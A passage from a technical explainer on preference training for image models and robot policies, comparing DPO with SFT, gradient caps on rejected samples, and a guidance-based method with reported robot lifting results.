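The rejected image is also useful when it shows the model a specific fault. In Reddy and colleagues' spelling experiment, DPO on near-identical pairs helped, while SFT on the preferred images didn't. But such pairs are also the most likely to worsen the model's fit to the preferred image, and removing the rejected image's gradient altogether would prevent the model from learning about the fault. If the damage comes late in training, a cap preserves more of this information, because the model can learn from the rejected image at full strength until it reaches the limit.

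*PrefPI*'s main method avoids the trade-off by never training the policy to get worse at anything. It trains one prediction on the preferred attempts and another on all successful attempts so far, both with the ordinary denoising loss. When the robot acts, classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions. On a real robot, three rounds of 50 labelled attempts raised the height of a carried object from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm.

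Guidance can still push too far. In one simulated task, where the starting policy's movements hardly varied, success fell to about 30%. The experimenters then compared two starting policies that differed only in how varied their training demonstrations were. The policy trained on more varied demonstrations learned to lift a bowl to about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time, while the other reached only 20 cm and succeeded about half the time. If image models behave the same way, a model that has lost variety in preference training would be harder to steer safely afterwards.
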